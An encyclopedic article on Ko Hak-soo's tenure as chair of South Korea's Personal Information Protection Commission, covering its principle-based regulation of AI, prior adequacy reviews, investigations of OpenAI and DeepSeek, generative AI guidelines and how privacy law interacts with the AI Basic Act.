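# Ko Hak-soo and South Korea's privacy regulator on AI regulation and the AI Basic Act

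## Ko Hak-soo, the privacy commission and its principle-based approach

Ko Hak-soo (born 1967) is a South Korean law professor who chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's data protection authority, from October 2022 to October 2025. English-language sources also spell his name Koh, Goh or Go. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after he took office, and much of his work as chair came to concern when companies may use personal data to build and run AI. During his term, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act, so Ko was never in charge of AI regulation as a whole. He influenced it through privacy law, which applies whenever an AI system handles information about people.

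He was an academic trained in law and economics when President Yoon Suk-yeol appointed him to the post on 6 October 2022. He studied economics at Seoul National University, then took a law degree at Columbia University and a doctorate in economics, as Ki-min Lee reported in *President Yoon Appoints Seoul National University Professor Ko Hak-su*. His PIPC career record lists four years at a New York law firm, a year at the Seoul firm Shin & Kim, and teaching posts at Yonsei University and, from 2007, at Seoul National University. His research there focused mainly on data privacy and AI law and policy, and he was president of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law from 2020 to 2022.

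A year later the UN Secretary-General chose him from about 2,000 candidates for the 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Ko said he would mediate between the countries that lead in AI and those that consume it, according to Asia Economy's *UN Appoints Go Hak-su, Chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. He left the PIPC at the start of October 2025 and returned to his professorship. His successor, Song Kyung-hee, took office on 10 October, as Jenny Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea's privacy watchdog inaugurates new chair with eye on AI ambitions*.

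### The commission and the law it enforces

The PIPC has been a central government agency since August 2020. It sits under the Prime Minister but is required by law to work independently. It has nine commissioners, of whom only the chair and vice chair are standing members, so its decisions during Ko's term were not his alone. It writes guidance, investigates companies and public bodies, and fines them. It is also small, with 172 employees in four departments and 15 teams when Jenny Lee (2023) interviewed Ko for *South Korea's privacy chief reflects on a year of transformation*. Ko told her that demand for new policies and guidelines was growing faster than ever.

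The underlying law is the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), or PIPA. It covers information about a living person, such as a name or a photograph of their face, that identifies them either alone or when easily combined with other information.

Anyone who wants to use such information needs a legal basis under PIPA, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. In practice, Korean companies rely heavily on consent. The PIPC (2026) described PIPA as "largely consent-based", with a legal basis needed at each stage of collecting, using and passing on data, and conceded that people who face repeated consent prompts stop reading them.

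Besides having a legal basis, a company that processes personal data must follow PIPA's rule of purpose limitation. It must state why it collects the data, collect only the minimum needed for that purpose, and not use the data beyond it. This rule creates problems for AI developers. A hospital that took scans to treat its patients cannot simply give them to engineers to train a diagnostic model, and nobody can ask permission from the millions of strangers whose words or faces are in a training set.

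PIPA gives developers two main ways to use personal data without consent. The first is to pseudonymise the data, altering it so that it cannot identify a person without additional information, and then use it for scientific research. PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, so company laboratories qualify. The second is to rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that applies only where the developer's interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

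Each has a weakness. The second requires weighing interests, and a company that does this alone cannot know whether the PIPC would reach the same conclusion. Pseudonymisation works well on tables of records but badly on street video or recorded speech, where the altered data often produce a poorer model. Industry has made that complaint for years, as Shin & Kim's *｢개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026) records, and legislators took it up in the 2026 amendment to PIPA.

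### The case for principles

On 3 August 2023 the PIPC published a policy direction on the safe use of personal data in the age of AI, which it announced in the press release *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023), roughly "A first step towards trust-based data norms for AI". Revenue in the Korean AI industry had doubled in two years, to nearly 4 trillion won in 2022, and companies entering the industry complained that they could not tell whether their collection and use of data broke the law. The PIPC answered that it would regulate AI by principles rather than detailed provisions, setting general duties and explaining through guidance and individual cases what they require.

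The policy direction applied this to four stages in the life of an AI product:

- In planning, developers should build privacy protection into the design and work alongside the company's privacy staff.
- In collecting data, they should follow separate principles for ordinary personal data, publicly available data, video and biometric data.
- In training, they may use pseudonymised data for AI research and development without separate consent, provided they guard against re-identification, for instance through linkage with another dataset.
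- Once the service is on the market, they owe users transparency and a way to exercise their rights. The PIPC left the details of this to later guidelines.

The PIPC also told developers that, since nobody can remove every risk in advance, it would judge their precautions by how much effort they had put into reducing the risks. Ko said in the release that practical work to minimise intrusions on privacy mattered more than an unconditional pursuit of "zero risk".

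In talks and interviews he explained his reasons more fully, including the speed of change. At the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea on 18 July 2024 he said that PIPA came from "the analog era" and that regulators had "no choice" but to move from rules to principles, as Cho reported in *Amcham hosts discussion on privacy policies in AI era*. His complaint about the law's age is fair, since the PIPC traces its consent-centred design to the mid-1990s, though "analog" is a stretch for a law that dates from 2011. A duty to collect no more data than necessary still applies when engineers abandon a technique, unlike a rule written for that technique.

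His other reason, he told Jenny Lee, was that misguided regulation could halt technical progress and endanger privacy at the same time. He said the PIPC should lay down principles and then fit regulation to "the nuances of each case". People kept asking him whether he stood for protecting data or using it. He rejected the choice and said the issue was "establishing trust".

Ko made the argument most fully after leaving office, in *Innovation and Data Privacy Are Not Natural Enemies*, a 2026 essay for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. He argues that uncertainty about whether a lawful way to use the data exists often holds innovation back, rather than privacy protection itself, and he blames "poorly engineered compliance pathways." An AI service can reach the market before regulators have worked out how the law applies to it. Because an investigation may follow, a company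 that cannot predict the outcome hesitates to launch at all. Ko thinks AI makes this worse than older technologies did because the data are vast and unstructured, developers combine several models, and someone may fine-tune the result later.

The evidence partly supports Ko. Companies did complain of uncertainty, in 2023 and again later, but some of that uncertainty came from the principles themselves. In its plan for 2025, the PIPC acknowledged that businesses had trouble applying the principle-based regime to new technology and promised more concrete standards, especially for small firms, according to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025). Ko concedes in his essay that the lack of specificity is a major drawback of principles. He says this is why the PIPC had to publish so much guidance, on pseudonymising images and speech, synthetic data, automated decisions, and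 cameras mounted on cars and delivery robots. Guidance takes time, though. In August 2023 the PIPC scheduled its guideline on publicly available data, which matters a great deal to anyone training a language model, for March 2024, but it did not publish the guideline until July.

A second and seemingly more serious difficulty is that the law clearly prohibited some uses. The same 2025 plan included a proposal to let developers use original data, with faces and voices intact, where pseudonymised data would not be adequate. Guidance could not have permitted this, because the obstacle was purpose limitation itself. Ko's claim therefore fits the reuse of original data for training much less well than it fits services that PIPA allows if the company adds the right safeguards.

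Ko also wanted South Korea to find its own path between the EU and the United States. In a Korea Herald interview, *South Korea strives to set global standards for data protection* (Jie, 2023), he described the EU's approach as comprehensive and risk-based, and the American one as decentralised and focused on particular applications. He said South Korea differed from both because it had one of the world's densest clusters of growing AI companies and large internet firms of its own, Naver and Kakao. He added that the PIPC was "willing to reflect industry-wide voices more than the EU". This argument from industrial structure explains why a Korean government would want flexible rules, but not why a Korean whose photograph ends up in a training set should have weaker or stronger protection than a German.

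The contrast with Europe also looks smaller in the later essay, where Ko describes the Korean approach as principles "combined with risk-based operationalization". He means that a company should assess risks periodically, match its safeguards to them, and combine several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The amount of work the PIPC does with individual companies before launch remains distinctive.

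### The tools

The 2023 policy direction sorted companies' questions into three groups. If a company only wanted to know whether something was legal, a new AI privacy team would interpret the law for it. If PIPA did not cover the plan or prohibited it, the team would refer the company to a regulatory sandbox. If the plan could comply with PIPA given certain safeguards, the company could apply for a prior adequacy review.

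The review, which has run since October 2023, is the tool most closely associated with Ko. A company that volunteers for it submits a plan describing what data it will collect, how it will collect and process them, what risks it expects and what protections it proposes. The PIPC then works out with the company how PIPA applies to the service, in principle within 60 days. If the company carries out the agreed safeguards and the PIPC finds them adequate, the PIPC will not sanction it for that processing unless circumstances change. In the essay, Ko calls this a trade in which the company agrees to concrete safeguards and later audits in return for less uncertainty.

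By September 2025 the PIPC had completed 15 reviews, and seven of the services had launched or were in testing, according to Ko's exit interview with Asia Economy, *Goh Haksoo, Chairperson of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. They include an AI assistant from Kakao and a service from the payments company Toss that lets shoppers pay with their faces. The PIPC cleared Toss's service in March 2024, and the service launched in September 2025. About five months later it had more than two million subscribers, by Toss's count.

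A clearance covers only the service under review. When Toss launched Face Pass, a separate product that checks identities at event venues, the PIPC said publicly that it had not reviewed the product (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Information Protection Commission clarified that Toss's "Face Pass" service has not*).

Companies that went through the review told the PIPC that it had reduced their uncertainty, and many asked for more anonymised precedents, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC says companies credit pre-launch reviews with cutting legal uncertainty* (2025). The praise should be treated somewhat cautiously because the companies had volunteered for the review and the PIPC itself reported what they said. The request is more informative, because principle-based regulation depends on cases to show what the principles mean, and 15 cases in two years do little for everyone else if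 outsiders cannot read the reasoning. The PIPC said it would publish summaries and strengthen the programme's legal foundation.

The no-action letter is a lighter procedure, which the PIPC borrowed from financial regulation. An organisation describes exactly how it will process pseudonymised data, and the PIPC, if it finds nothing unlawful, notifies it that no administrative action will follow. Preparation began earlier, but the procedure started officially in November 2025, after Ko had left. The first letter went to Seoul National University Hospital that December, for an international research project using the pseudonymised records of patients who had died. MLex's *South Korea approves research use of deceased patients' data with safeguards* (2025) gives the reasoning: PIPA protects only the living, and the hospital had removed everything that could identify surviving relatives. That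 was a fairly easy case. Whether the letters will lead institutions to use more data is an open question, as Wooyoung Lee (2026) wrote in *South Korea's no-action letter offers assurance, but will it revive data use?*

Through both of those procedures, an applicant learns what the law already allows. A regulatory sandbox goes further and exempts a company from an existing rule, or suspends the rule, within limits of time, place and scale. Developers of self-driving cars and delivery robots have used it to train their systems on street video without blurring the people in it, since blurring every passer-by would be extremely cumbersome. In return, the PIPC sets conditions, typically that the company strictly control who can see the footage and record where it came from. A July 2025 sandbox case concerned AI that detects voice phishing (telephone fraud).

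In a Personal Data Innovation Zone, an organisation builds an environment with tighter security than usual, and vetted researchers inside it get more freedom than usual. They can keep data for up to five years, with possible renewal, and reuse data they would otherwise have to destroy after one project. Reviewers can check a sample, rather than the whole dataset, for adequate pseudonymisation. Seven organisations have qualified, including Statistics Korea and the Korea National Cancer Center.

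Ko's essay also describes a quick fact-finding review, which the PIPC used in early 2024 to examine the major language models.

### A worked example: Meta and the fake celebrities

Scammers on Facebook had been running investment advertisements that used the faces of celebrities who weren't involved. Meta, Facebook's owner, wanted to detect these advertisements with facial recognition. Meta could ask the celebrities for consent, but to check whether a face in a suspicious advertisement belongs to a registered celebrity, the software must first measure that face, which may belong to a stranger who hasn't consented. Meta had reason to be careful, because in 2021 it was fined 6.46 billion won for creating and storing facial recognition templates of 200,000 Korean users without proper consent, according to Biometric Update's *Meta cleared to fight 'celeb-bait' ads with facial recognition in South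 Korea*.

Meta applied for a prior adequacy review before launching in South Korea, and the commissioners approved the result on 28 May 2025. Asia Economy's *"Stop Celebrity Impersonation Ads"... Meta Discusses New Technology Implementation* describes the design. Meta stores a consenting celebrity's facial features as a set of numbers, which it deletes if the celebrity withdraws consent. When Meta identifies an advertisement or account as a suspected impersonation, the software extracts the same kind of numbers from the faces in it, compares them once with the celebrity's, and deletes them immediately. If they match, Meta can remove the advertisement or block the account, with human review and a procedure for objections where necessary. Meta may not use the technology for anything else. It must tell users in its privacy policy that their photographs may go through this one-time check, and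 it must give the PIPC server logs as proof of the deletions.

Ko calls the safeguard "temporary embedding". An embedding is the set of numbers that represents the face. A stranger's template now exists only for the length of one comparison, whereas Meta had built up a store of templates by 2021.

In exchange, the PIPC assured Meta that the design fits the commission's reading of PIPA. This assurance protects Meta from sanctions as long as it keeps to the terms and circumstances stay the same. Ko writes that the temporary embedding resolved the legality question "in part", but he does not name the legal basis that covers the strangers' faces, which another company with a similar idea would want to know.

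### Adviser and enforcer

Prior adequacy review puts the PIPC in an awkward position because the agency helps a company design a product and later has to decide whether to punish the company over it. An agency that has approved a design has some reason to go on finding it lawful, and regular contact with companies may lead its staff to see things as the companies do. Two features of the arrangement make leniency a serious concern. In 2023 the PIPC made its investigation bureau responsible for setting up the review, which put advice and enforcement in the same bureau. Ko also holds that a regulator must signal consistently that it will not use what companies reveal in these procedures against them. Few companies would volunteer without that promise, but it appeals as much to companies with doubtful practices as to careful ones.

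Ko's essay does not answer this objection directly. He writes that such tools need institutional credibility, but there he mostly means credibility with nervous companies. The audits and the demand for expertise are the parts of his argument that could reassure the public. He says case-by-case review is credible only if the regulator has its own knowledge of data engineering, AI system design, security and the measurement of privacy risk. Without it, officials would presumably have to take the company's word for what its software does.

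The PIPC's audit record is encouraging but short. It reported in September 2025 that seven reviewed services had passed follow-up checks on consent, notice, encryption and de-identification. The PIPC has also penalized large companies. In 2024, the year before it cleared the celebrity service, it fined Meta 21.6 billion won for illegally collecting sensitive data such as users' political views and sexual orientation. Fines and penalties for 2025 came to 167.7 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times*, and the increase was due to a single case, the data breach at the mobile operator SK Telecom. But none of these penalties concerned a service that the PIPC had approved beforehand, and a harder test would be whether it penalizes a reviewed service that breaks its terms.

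Expertise depends on staff, and the PIPC had few. It had around 31 investigators for four years. In his exit interview, Ko said that several departments shared the work of prevention because the commission lacked the budget and organisation, and he called for a separate "Prevention Bureau" to take it over. He wanted the bureau to reduce risk and legal uncertainty, but it could also help keep the advisers apart from the investigators.

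In December 2025, under Song, the PIPC got a more modest expansion: a senior director for prevention, a pre-inspection division of seven people and six more investigators, according to MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025). In January 2026 it banned its staff from meeting stakeholders in pending cases, according to its *Notice / Press Release* list for that month.

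## Applying privacy law to generative AI

The National Assembly passed PIPA long before companies sold chatbots trained on the open web. In 2021, before Ko arrived, the PIPC confirmed in a case against Scatter Lab, a Korean chatbot developer, that the law covers personal data in AI training sets, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. It was still unclear what the law required of a company like OpenAI, and the PIPC worked that out through enforcement and guidance.

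### OpenAI and the language model review

The first generative AI case of Ko's term concerned an ordinary data leak. For nine hours on the night of 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source caching software showed some ChatGPT Plus subscribers other people's names, email and billing addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The leak exposed 687 users in South Korea. The PIPC opened an investigation that month and announced the result on 27 July, as The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports. After consulting technical experts, it decided that OpenAI had taken the normally expected precautions, so it did not penalise the company for poor security. It did fine OpenAI for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of discovering it. The fine was 3.6 million won, which The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687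 Korean users* (2024) converts to $2,829.

The PIPC also found wider problems in how OpenAI dealt with Korean users. The privacy policy was only in English and did not clearly explain how OpenAI destroyed data or which contractors handled it. OpenAI had no separate consent step at sign-up and accepted users from the age of 13, although PIPA requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. The PIPC recommended improvements and said it would inspect the major AI services. The fine did not depend on ChatGPT being an AI service, since a web shop with the same bug and delay would have broken the same rule.

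The inspections began in November 2023 and took about five months. They were the quick fact-finding review that Ko describes in his essay. With the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the PIPC examined OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and the Korean AI company Wrtn, all of which MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) lists. The commissioners adopted the findings on 27 March 2024. They concluded that the companies generally met PIPA's basic requirements, but the weaknesses they found were specific to this technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?*:

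- Training data could include resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers) and credit card numbers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did too little to remove them beforehand. The PIPC offered the companies a list of web addresses where Koreans' details were exposed.
- Employees or contractors read users' conversations in order to correct the model's answers and build new training data, which users could hardly have guessed. The PIPC recommended a clear notice and an easier way for users to delete what they had typed.
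- Services built on the same model differed in how well they protected personal data. The PIPC recommended procedures for fixing vulnerabilities quickly.

The review ended there, without fines. Ko later summed up the outcome as "several minor corrective recommendations". "Minor" describes the legal consequences better than the findings, because a model trained on identity numbers may repeat one to a stranger. "Corrective" is also slightly inaccurate. The PIPC issues correction recommendations for clear violations and improvement recommendations where a violation is uncertain, and reports from 2024 describe the second kind. Still, the recommendations gave the PIPC a list of expected safeguards, which it soon applied to later entrants.

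### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the PIPC asked its headquarters in writing how it handled personal data, and began its own technical analysis. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. On 15 February the company stopped new downloads from the Korean app stores.

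The PIPC told The Korea Times (2025) that this seemed to be the first time DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, whereas other governments had blocked it. But the PIPC had recommended the suspension, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). DeepSeek could have refused, but it would have risked stronger action. People who already had the app or used the website could continue using the service, and the PIPC only urged them not to enter personal information.

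At a briefing on 27 March, Ko said that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and was trying to comply, and that investigators had confirmed that user data went to cloud servers belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Asked about open-source models, including DeepSeek's, he called their use by companies "something to be encouraged", as long as the authorities watched for security problems (The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)). It makes sense to distinguish the models from DeepSeek's own service, because a Korean company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers doesn't have to send anyone's prompts to China.

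The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers. One of them, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Volcano Engine, received the text of users' prompts as well as device and network information. DeepSeek said it needed the provider to improve security and the user interface. The PIPC replied that this did not require whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek had also trained on users' prompts without letting them opt out, and it did not check the age of new users. It fixed both problems during the investigation.

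The number of users affected by DeepSeek's overseas transfers is uncertain. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the PIPC estimated the transfers may have involved 1.5 million users. That figure seems to come from multiplying 50,000 daily users by the 30 days of service, which would count someone who used the service every day thirty times.

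The PIPC issued correction recommendations on the clear violations, calling on DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, destroy the prompts already at Volcano Engine and publish its privacy policy in Korean. It also issued improvement recommendations on security, children's data, a domestic representative and the safeguards from the 2024 review. A correction recommendation is not binding at first, but it gains the force of a formal order if the company accepts it within ten days. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks.

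Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had published a Korean policy with a section on PIPA and let users refuse the overseas transfers. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* quoted an official as saying that the PIPC had not yet verified that the old prompts were deleted. In March, Ko had said both sides would need to agree that preparations were sufficient. But by April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the head of investigations, Nam Seok, said DeepSeek could decide when to resume.

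*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) treats the Korean case as a success for engagement, with compliance and a restored service within about ten weeks. That seems right for the opt-out, the age check and the Korean policy, which an outsider can check in the app, but less certain for the deletion. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, but the event on that date was the final of a competition for good public administration, which is weak evidence that Volcano Engine deleted anything.

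### Public data and the test for using it

These cases left open the most important question for developers, which is whether they may train on personal data from the open web at all. The PIPC answered it in its July 2024 guide on publicly available data. Ko said at the time that AI was advancing "at an exponential rate" but that nobody had explained well enough how to use such data lawfully and safely.

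The PIPC concluded that a developer may rely on legitimate interests, under Article 15(1)(6) of PIPA, if it passes a three-step test. The developer must have a legitimate purpose and state it specifically, the data must be necessary for that purpose, and the developer's interest must clearly outweigh the rights of the people whose data it uses. PPC Land's *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines*, which dates the guide a year too late, gives the PIPC's example of the second step, in which a developer of medical diagnostic AI should leave out people's income and property.

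The word "clearly" makes PIPA, as written, stricter than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, under which a company may rely on its interest unless the individual's rights override it. In practice, much depends on safeguards, because they reduce the harm to individuals that is weighed against the company's interest. The PIPC listed many, from checking where a dataset came from to filtering a model's output, and told developers they could choose a suitable combination and need not adopt them all. Developers must also name their main data sources in their privacy policies and let people ask for deletion.

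A council of 30 outside experts helped write the guide. The council's co-chair, Kyunghoon Bae, who ran LG AI Research, welcomed the guide because it gave developers a lawful basis for using public data. Industry thus helped design the test it would have to pass, although the PIPC also consulted academics and civil society.

In December 2024 the PIPC added a risk management model, which is a procedure for working out which safeguards a system needs. Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「AI 프라이버시 리스크 관리모델」 제시* (2024) sets out the steps. A company describes what the AI is for, identifies the risks of that use, estimates how likely and serious each one is, and picks measures to reduce them. It repeats this as the system changes. The risks depend heavily on the use. A text generator may memorise and leak training data, whereas a system that scores job applicants mainly threatens people's rights over automated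 decisions. The technical measures include removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated text more readily, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's record can be picked out.

### The 2025 guidelines

On 6 August 2025, two months before Ko left, the PIPC brought this material together in its guidelines on generative AI. It had been drafting them with outside experts since the start of the year. The guidelines divide a project into four stages, which Shin & Kim summarise.

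In the first stage, the company sets its purpose. It writes down what the system is for, who will use it, how people might misuse it and what it cannot do. It then finds a legal basis for each kind of data:

| Data | Legal basis in PIPA | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available data | Legitimate interests, Article 15(1)(6) | The company's interest clearly outweighs people's rights |
| Users' data, original purpose | The basis used at collection, such as consent or a contract | Training falls within that purpose |
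| Users' data, related purpose | Additional use, Article 15(3) | The company can show a reasonable connection to the original purpose |
| Users' data, new purpose | Pseudonymisation, Article 28-2 | The use counts as scientific research, statistics or archiving |
| Users' data, none of the above | Article 18(2) | For example, separate consent |

In the strategy stage, the company decides how to obtain a model. If it buys access to a commercial model, its main protection is the contract. The PIPC recommends business licences under which the provider doesn't keep the inputs or train on them. If the company downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, it should check where the training data came from and install security updates. Baker McKenzie explains that a company that builds its own model is responsible for everything. The PIPC also advises a privacy impact assessment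 for large or sensitive datasets.

Safeguards at the training stage cover the data, the model and the system around the model. The company respects "no scraping" notices and removes or disguises identity, account and card numbers in the data. It trains the model further to give safer answers and protects it against attacks that try to extract the training data. It also controls access to the model and filters its inputs and outputs.

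Before deployment, the company tests for accuracy and privacy leaks and publishes an acceptable use policy. Afterwards, it needs a channel for complaints about harmful output and a way for people to exercise their rights, including the right to object to an automated decision. Duties to label AI output come from the AI Basic Act rather than privacy law.

### A worked example: a shop's chatbot

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a chatbot that answers questions about products, deliveries and returns. It plans to fine-tune (further train) an open-weight model on public posts from home-improvement forums and five years of its own customer service records.

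To use the forum posts, the shop needs to pass the legitimate interests test. "Answering customers' questions about furniture" is a specific and lawful purpose, while "improving our AI" would be too vague. The shop may collect only what it needs for that purpose, which includes threads about assembling wardrobes but not usernames or a post in which somebody explains that she needs a lower bed because of her illness. The hardest step is weighing the shop's interests against those of the posters. The shop's interest is commercial, and people wrote the posts for other forum members, not for a retailer's software. If the shop skips forums that prohibit scraping, removes names and contact details, filters the chatbot's answers and names its sources in its privacy policy, little harm to the posters remains and it has a good case. If it copies whole forums with the names attached, it would probably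 fail, since it could have achieved the same purpose with less data.

The customer service records are a different case because customers gave the shop their data for a purpose, and the shop could argue that training falls within it. The Asia Business Daily reported that, at the launch of the guidelines, the PIPC said companies may improve their AI services with data they collected by consent, by contract or on legitimate interests. The shop's argument is fairly strong if its terms mention improving customer support.

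If the terms mention only handling complaints, the shop can argue under Article 15(3) that a support chatbot is reasonably related to support. The article also requires the shop to consider whether customers would be worse off and whether it has taken precautions such as encryption. The argument is much weaker if the shop wants to sell the chatbot to other retailers, because customers reporting a broken table leg would not have expected that.

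For that plan, pseudonymisation under Article 28-2 is the better route if the development work qualifies as scientific research. The shop would replace names, addresses and order numbers, and search the messages for other identifying details, which is laborious in free text. Call recordings are even harder to pseudonymise. If the pseudonymised versions are useless for training, the remaining options are separate consent or the route for original data that the National Assembly added in August 2026 (PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026)).

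The shop might instead paste its records into a commercial chatbot. Cho Soo-young, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, considers this case in a KISA report that 최 (2026) summarised in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야*. The AI company is the shop's contractor as long as it only summarises complaints or drafts replies, but if it trains its own model on the records, the shop may have handed customers' data to a third party, which requires the customers' consent or another legal basis. An opt-out setting does not help the customers, because the account belongs to the shop. Cho therefore advises companies to prohibit such training in the contract.

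### How much the guidelines settle

Ko said he expected the guidelines to "resolve legal uncertainties in the field" and to make privacy protection a systematic part of developing generative AI. Baker McKenzie said they had resolved a long-standing uncertainty by confirming that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for processing public data. But at the end of the year, the Korea Legislation Research Institute, a state research body, wrote in *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) that developers' greatest difficulty was still that "the lawful basis other than consent is unclear".

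Both can be right, because the PIPC has told developers which article to use but they must still do the weighing themselves unless they ask for a prior adequacy review. The guidelines are not binding, but Baker McKenzie expects the PIPC to use them as its standard in investigations and says that compliance gives companies an affirmative defence. That seems too strong, at least in court, where a judge hearing a damages claim could weigh the interests differently. A complaint from Korean civil society groups, who allege that Meta and X unlawfully collected personal data to train AI, may show how the PIPC itself weighs them. The complaint has led to preliminary fact-finding, according to MLex's *Meta, X face privacy scrutiny over AI training with user data*.

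Transparency problems have also persisted despite guidance. In March 2026, under Song, the PIPC found that generative AI companies' privacy policies were still lacking and called in eleven companies, including all six from the 2024 review (The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*). In April it added an appendix on generative AI to its instructions for writing such policies (The Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Policies to Become Simpler and More Specific in Response to AI*).

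### Deleting data from a trained model

PIPA gives people the right to have their data deleted. A company can delete a row from a database, but a language model stores what it has learned across billions of parameters, and no one can identify which ones hold a particular phone number. The 2024 guide mentions machine unlearning, techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, but leaves open whether a company must use them.

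In an August 2026 interview, Money Today's *Song Kyung-hee*, Song said that the right to deletion still applies but the PIPC will not require machine unlearning. She said this is because retraining a large model without the data costs too much, and nobody can fully verify whether the cheaper, approximate methods have worked. A company that receives a deletion request should first filter the information out of the model's answers, then fine-tune the model, and consider retraining if necessary. The PIPC will judge whether the company made enough effort given the technical limits. Song added that the French and Canadian privacy authorities hold similar views.

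This is a reasonable reading of the technology, but it changes what the right to deletion means. Someone who asks for deletion gets a promise that the chatbot will not repeat her phone number, but the number may remain in the model. A filter can miss an oddly worded question. It is also part of the service rather than the model, so anyone can run the model without it if the developer has released the parameters publicly.

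The PIPC has been much tougher when the data were obtained unlawfully from the start. In January 2025, while Ko was chair, it found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent 40 million users' data to Alipay without their consent, and that Alipay had used the data to build a customer-scoring model. It ordered Alipay to destroy the model, according to IAPP. A scoring model is presumably far cheaper to replace than a large language model, and it is unclear whether the PIPC would give the same order to a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a chatbot.

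## How the AI Basic Act and privacy law fit together

The PIPC ordered Alipay to destroy its scoring model in January 2025, before the AI Basic Act was in force. PIPA already gave the commission the authority it needed. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and gave the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) oversight of AI in general, so many companies now have both MSIT and the PIPC regulating the same product.

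### What the Act requires

The Act combines support for the AI industry with a fairly small set of duties. Legislators merged 19 bills into it in November 2024, according to Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). An earlier version had lapsed after civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to its principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later, which the new Act left out. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral observer, since he advised MSIT in 2021 against copying the EU and led the drafting of a proposal that became the prototype for the government's planned amendments. But he quotes the Act's main articles in full, so much of his account is easy to check.

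The heaviest duties concern high-impact AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed area. The list, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), includes drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, school assessment and loan decisions. Providers must check in advance whether their systems qualify and can ask MSIT to confirm. Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. They must also "endeavor" to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. There is no penalty for skipping this assessment, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had one. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law bans no uses of AI.

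Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses it, and must label the output. The enforcement decree lets a company label output with an on-screen logo as long as the output stays inside the service. Once a user downloads or shares the output, it needs a watermark. The watermark can be machine-readable if at least one visible or audible notice accompanies it, but a realistic deepfake needs a mark that people can perceive. These duties apply only to businesses, so someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial tool has no duties under the Act.

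A third group of duties applies to very large systems. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) over all of training. The duties apply only if the system also uses state-of-the-art technology and could cause broad and serious harm. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to MSIT. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had reached the threshold, though a few American ones probably had.

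MSIT can inspect companies, demand records and order companies to correct or stop a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, MSIT can fine a company for defying an order, failing to notify users or failing to appoint a required domestic representative. MSIT can therefore fine a company for neglecting human oversight only after the company defies an order to fix the problem.

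Even these powers are mostly on hold. After a bill to delay the Act by three years failed to win support in committee, MSIT announced a one-year grace period on investigations and fines, with exceptions only for serious matters such as deaths or human rights abuses. Ordinary enforcement will therefore not start until January 2027. The grace period does not affect the PIPC's powers under PIPA.

### Two regulators

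The Future of Privacy Forum describes MSIT and the PIPC as parallel AI regulators, MSIT by law and the PIPC in practice. It adds that the Act does not appear to acknowledge the PIPC's role. The articles on high-impact AI and safety support this description, since they name only the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, publish the detailed requirements and receive reports.

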